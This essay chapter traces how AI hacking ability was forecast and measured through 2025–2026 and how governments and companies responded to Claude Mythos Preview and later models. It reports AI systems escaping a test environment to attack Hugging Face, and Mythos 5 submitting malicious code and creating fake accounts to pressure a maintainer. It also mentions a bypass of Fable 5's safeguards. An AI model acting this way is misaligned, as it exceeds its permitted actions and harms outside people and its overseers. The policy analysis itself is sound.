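AI Digest's forecasters were further off on hacking than on any other benchmark. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 20 points too low. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public.

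Hacking is the best available test of both halves of the argument from precursors. Researchers had measured AI's hacking ability for years, so we can check how much warning there was. Governments and companies then had to respond, and we know when they took most of their steps.

### The signs before April 2026

Most of the measurements come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text called the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, began tracking models' hacking skills in 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely manage beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

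In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Part of the rise may come from comparing a general model with one that OpenAI had trained for programming. On 10 December, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach "high", the second-highest danger level on its scale.

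At about the same time, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio observed that AI systems had begun to find large numbers of "zero days", flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein treats this remark as a warning of what came four months later. Danzig and RAND had also given warnings during 2025.

The exercises were precursors in the strict sense, because an attack on a real network combines skills that they test one at a time. But a good score on them didn't show when a model would be able to carry out a whole attack. To test that ability, the AI Security Institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model before Mythos Preview had completed all the steps. The best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed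 16 on average.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to do this, since

0.963^32 ≈ 30%

With a 99% chance of success at each step, it would finish the attack 72% of the time. A count of finished attacks, like other all-or-nothing tests, would have shown no progress until April.

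### How far Mythos Preview stood above the trend

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then develop an exploit, a way of using it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. Its method works roughly like this. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer then looks for the values at which

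score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes closest to all the published results. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. Epoch AI compared each model with the straight line that the index had followed since early 2025:

months ahead = (index − trend value on that date) / monthly rise of the trend

If the trend rose by 2 points a month (an invented figure), a model 14 points above it would be 7 months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

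On the old trend, an ability like this was due around November 2026. It came seven months earlier, in April. That gap is small by the standard of AI Impacts, which counted only jumps of more than ten years, but it is longer than the four months between OpenAI's December warning and Mythos Preview. An institution that had extrapolated carefully in December and planned for November would have had four months to prepare instead of eleven.

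The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the trend covers little more than a year and a handful of benchmarks account for much of the jump. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest achievable score on some of the benchmarks. For one, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws could be exploited in the required way, though any ceiling of 50% or more gave nearly the same result.

### The case that the alarm was overdone

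Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models were also near the maximum score on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show, while newer and harder tests showed a clear gap between them.

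The sceptics have a much better case on finding flaws. The team that maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, had already scanned its code with several AI programs. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw that somebody has pointed to is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but the result still suggests that part of the ability existed before the announcement.

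However, after Mythos Preview arrived, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in their software rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models like this one had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. A company that spends several times as much on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an old model, and nobody has compared the models at equal cost.

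Epoch AI concluded that the advance was large for writing exploits but uncertain for discovering flaws. A lower rate of false alarms still matters, because a person has to check every report. For example, a hypothetical team that can check 100 reports a week would fix 10 flaws if one report in ten were real, and 50 if half were.

The most dramatic descriptions went beyond the evidence of the time. Goldstein called the model's abilities perhaps the most devastating cyberweapon capability in history. In the same month, the AI Security Institute said only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and its tests did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm.

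### From a weak network to a hardened one

That cautious reading soon needed revising. In April Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. When the institute tested the April version, the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as Epoch AI noted in June. Barnett and Thiergart's point about failed tests applies here, because the failure reflected the version and the test more than the model family's abilities. The institute had also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so even its successes probably understated its abilities.

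In April the institute promised to build networks with real defences. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks had a median cost of $168.

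The models still faced no active defenders, the institute had switched off their safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Even so, in less than eight months models went from sometimes beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one. A security manager who took the April caveats as a reason to wait would have been relying on something that stopped being true within the year.

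### April to June: a restricted release and a recall

Anthropic responded on the day of the announcement with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of zero days, 99% of which were still unpatched. That figure reflects how much repair work remained more than it reflects negligence, since the software's makers had only just heard about the flaws or had not yet been told. Goldstein objected that the project would reach only a tiny part of the world's vulnerable systems, and that the government was mostly a bystander.

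The US government took eight weeks to act. President Trump postponed an expected order in May because of worries about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and signed it on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 30 days to

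- issue binding instructions for defending civilian federal computers,
- help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and
- set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

They had 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities, expand a hiring scheme for security specialists, and design a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners got them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order also rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence for new models.

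Ten days later the government stopped the release of a model anyway. On 9 June Anthropic had released two products built on the same new model: Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for trusted defenders. On 12 June a government directive under export-control law barred every foreign national from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the concern behind it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

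The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the one exploit in the researchers' report. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing office, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic trained an extra filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

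OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. The government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, they expected such abilities to be widely available within the year, but cited no secret intelligence for this.

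The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with old, unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. That reflects quite badly on the organisations they were addressing, because it means most had known what to do for years and could not blame AI for the state of their networks.

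### July to December: reorganisation and declarations

On 20 July Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed Kanishka Narayan as the country's first Cabinet-rank AI minister and broke up the science and technology department. Four days later Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, took charge of an AI Taskforce that reports to Burnham and now oversees the AI Security Institute (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026).

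Companies met officials in Washington on 4 August to go over a draft of the voluntary arrangement, three days after it was due. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would see the details.

Three days after that meeting, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its scale, in its forthcoming model Astra. Eight months earlier, it had been planning for "high". The disclosure was fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, from tests run over the previous few days. In December, the AI Security Institute said its own tests supported OpenAI's rating of Astra.

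But the company may have been weakening the staff who made such judgements. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and adds that some weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

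In the autumn, governments and companies mostly issued declarations. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported that month. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree on a global framework within a year. A week later Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and announced a Cabinet committee that he would chair.

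### What fits into two hundred days

Whether these responses were fast enough depends on the deadline. For criminal misuse, the deadline is T + B, where B is Toner's adaptation buffer. If open-weight models needed the usual six or seven months to match Mythos Preview, defenders had about 200 days from 7 April, or until late October. By coincidence, this is about as long as the seven months they had lost to the jump above the trend.

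| Response | Time needed | Possible in 200 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Take a model off the market | Hours | Yes |
| Sign a presidential order | 56 days in this case | Yes |
| Hire a federal employee | About 100 days on average | Yes, but with little time left for training |
| Install published fixes everywhere | Months, and on some systems never | Only in part |
| Issue a typical federal regulation | 2 to 3 years | No |
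| Pass a major law (the EU's AI Act) | More than 3 years from proposal to entry into force | No |

The row on fixes matters most for this danger. In March 2017 Microsoft published a free fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Two months was not enough time for those trusts to install a fix that was ready to use. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks on why power plants and water systems are even slower to install fixes. He says their operators often leave software alone for years because an update may stop it working with other equipment or cause failures elsewhere.

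AI also shortens the time in which a fix does any good. A published fix tells attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that half of the remaining users install a fix every 30 days (an invented rate). If attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, 25% of users are still exposed when they start. If an AI model cuts this to 5 days, the share is

0.5^(5/30) ≈ 89%

When software companies find and fix flaws faster, customers who are slow to install the fixes can be worse off for a while. Glasswing helps Microsoft's engineers much more directly than it helps a rural hospital. For the hospital, the useful part of the June order is its promise of government help.

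This arithmetic does not cover laboratory accidents, where B is zero. The Hugging Face attack was one such accident. Another happened during a test that the AI Security Institute ran in July with internet access on and safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute described the episode in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no harm resulted. The two accidents happened within weeks of each other, at two of the best-informed organisations in the world on AI hacking.

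### Knowledge

Preparedness means having the knowledge, legal authority and staff to respond before harm occurs. Institutions have a good record on knowledge, especially in Britain. The AI Security Institute could compare Mythos Preview with three years of earlier results, and it published its assessment the same month the model was announced. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Britain's AI expertise as among the deepest in the world and counts the country's early access to new models as a national asset.

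The American government's standards agency also had agreements already in place to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Collin Hogue-Spears, a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine, lists similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The recall of Fable 5 shows the limits of this access. Officials learned that somebody had got past the model's safeguards, but by Anthropic's account they treated a minor finding as a major one. They had no shared scale for rating its severity. Anthropic and several partners started drafting one only afterwards. It would score a bypass by how much new ability it unlocks, how many purposes that ability serves, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

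If such a scale had existed in May, the recall might not have happened, or the government might have been able to show that Anthropic was wrong. Writing one is the kind of preparation Danzig recommends, and someone could have done it without forecasting when a Mythos-like model would arrive.

### Authority

The June directive showed that the American government can stop a model within hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. But those powers were poorly suited to the problem, because they restrict access by nationality and officials wanted to close a gap in one product's safeguards. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software. The American organisations that got it back first went without it for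 two weeks.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. OpenAI wanted a fixed procedure too, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Companies have an interest in predictable rules, but they could still be right to ask for them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of three weaknesses in the voluntary arrangement: a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that some of the new tasks resemble those in President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to report the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The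 government began building the weaker voluntary system more than sixteen months later, after AI had learned to hack.

Britain knew more but had less power to act. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which reported in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The changes of July 2026 moved officials around but did not supply those powers.

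### Staff

Companies could reassign staff quickly. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by transferring people from other teams. A government can't do this as easily because it has far fewer researchers and engineers to transfer.

Trump's order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse or for the tools promised to states and towns, since the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funds. The order also calls for a hiring scheme to be widened within 60 days, but the specialists will come later. In October, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) went further and argued that the government had to rebuild expertise it was losing.

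Britain's institute has several times CAISI's budget, and Carnegie counts more than 12,500 people in the private testing and assurance industry that has grown up around it. The rest of the government has less capacity. A course that institute staff helped to create had reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. That is fewer than one in a thousand. In December, five months after the reorganisation, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, was still setting out *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. Breaking up a department in the middle of a response also means that people who should be dealing with the problem spend weeks finding out whom they now work for.

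### Whether warning or shock moved them

An optimist could reply that institutions did adapt, and much faster than readers of Kissinger or Yudkowsky would have expected. Anthropic held back a product it could have sold. The United States had a policy in 56 days, five countries issued a joint warning in 76, and a rival company published bad news about its own model within a day of reaching that conclusion. No disaster happened during this time. Data linked in Epoch AI's newsletter showed that security incidents had stayed flat up to October.

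The quiet is hard to interpret, because prepared institutions and lucky ones look the same until somebody attacks. It could mean that the restricted release and the safeguards worked, that the capability was less useful to criminals than people feared, or that criminals are slow to adopt new tools.

A lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, attributes the change in American policy to the new frontier models. Hogue-Spears likewise thinks that Mythos sped up the administration's return to examining models before release. Neither the rise from 27% to 76% nor OpenAI's warning in December had prompted the change. If the same 56 days had followed that warning, Trump would have signed the order on 4 February, and the clearinghouse would have been due a month before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Hospitals and utilities would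 also have had four more months to prepare.

"Shock" is perhaps too strong a word for April, because nobody had been harmed. Anthropic had demonstrated a capability, which is itself a precursor of the same capability in other hands, and governments acted before criminals were known to have it. They would not act on the earlier upward trend alone. This is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, but it means that the useful lead time began in April 2026 rather than in the autumn of 2025.

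Earlier warnings had also had some effect. Britain set up its institute in 2023, when there was little to measure except beginner exercises, and that is why it could assess Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's danger levels also predate the abilities they were meant for. People were willing to spend modest sums on expertise because of a forecast, but governments took on legal powers over companies only after a demonstration, if at all. The British government was told in September 2025 that it lacked the power to intervene in an AI crisis, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill a year later. In December 2026 Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.
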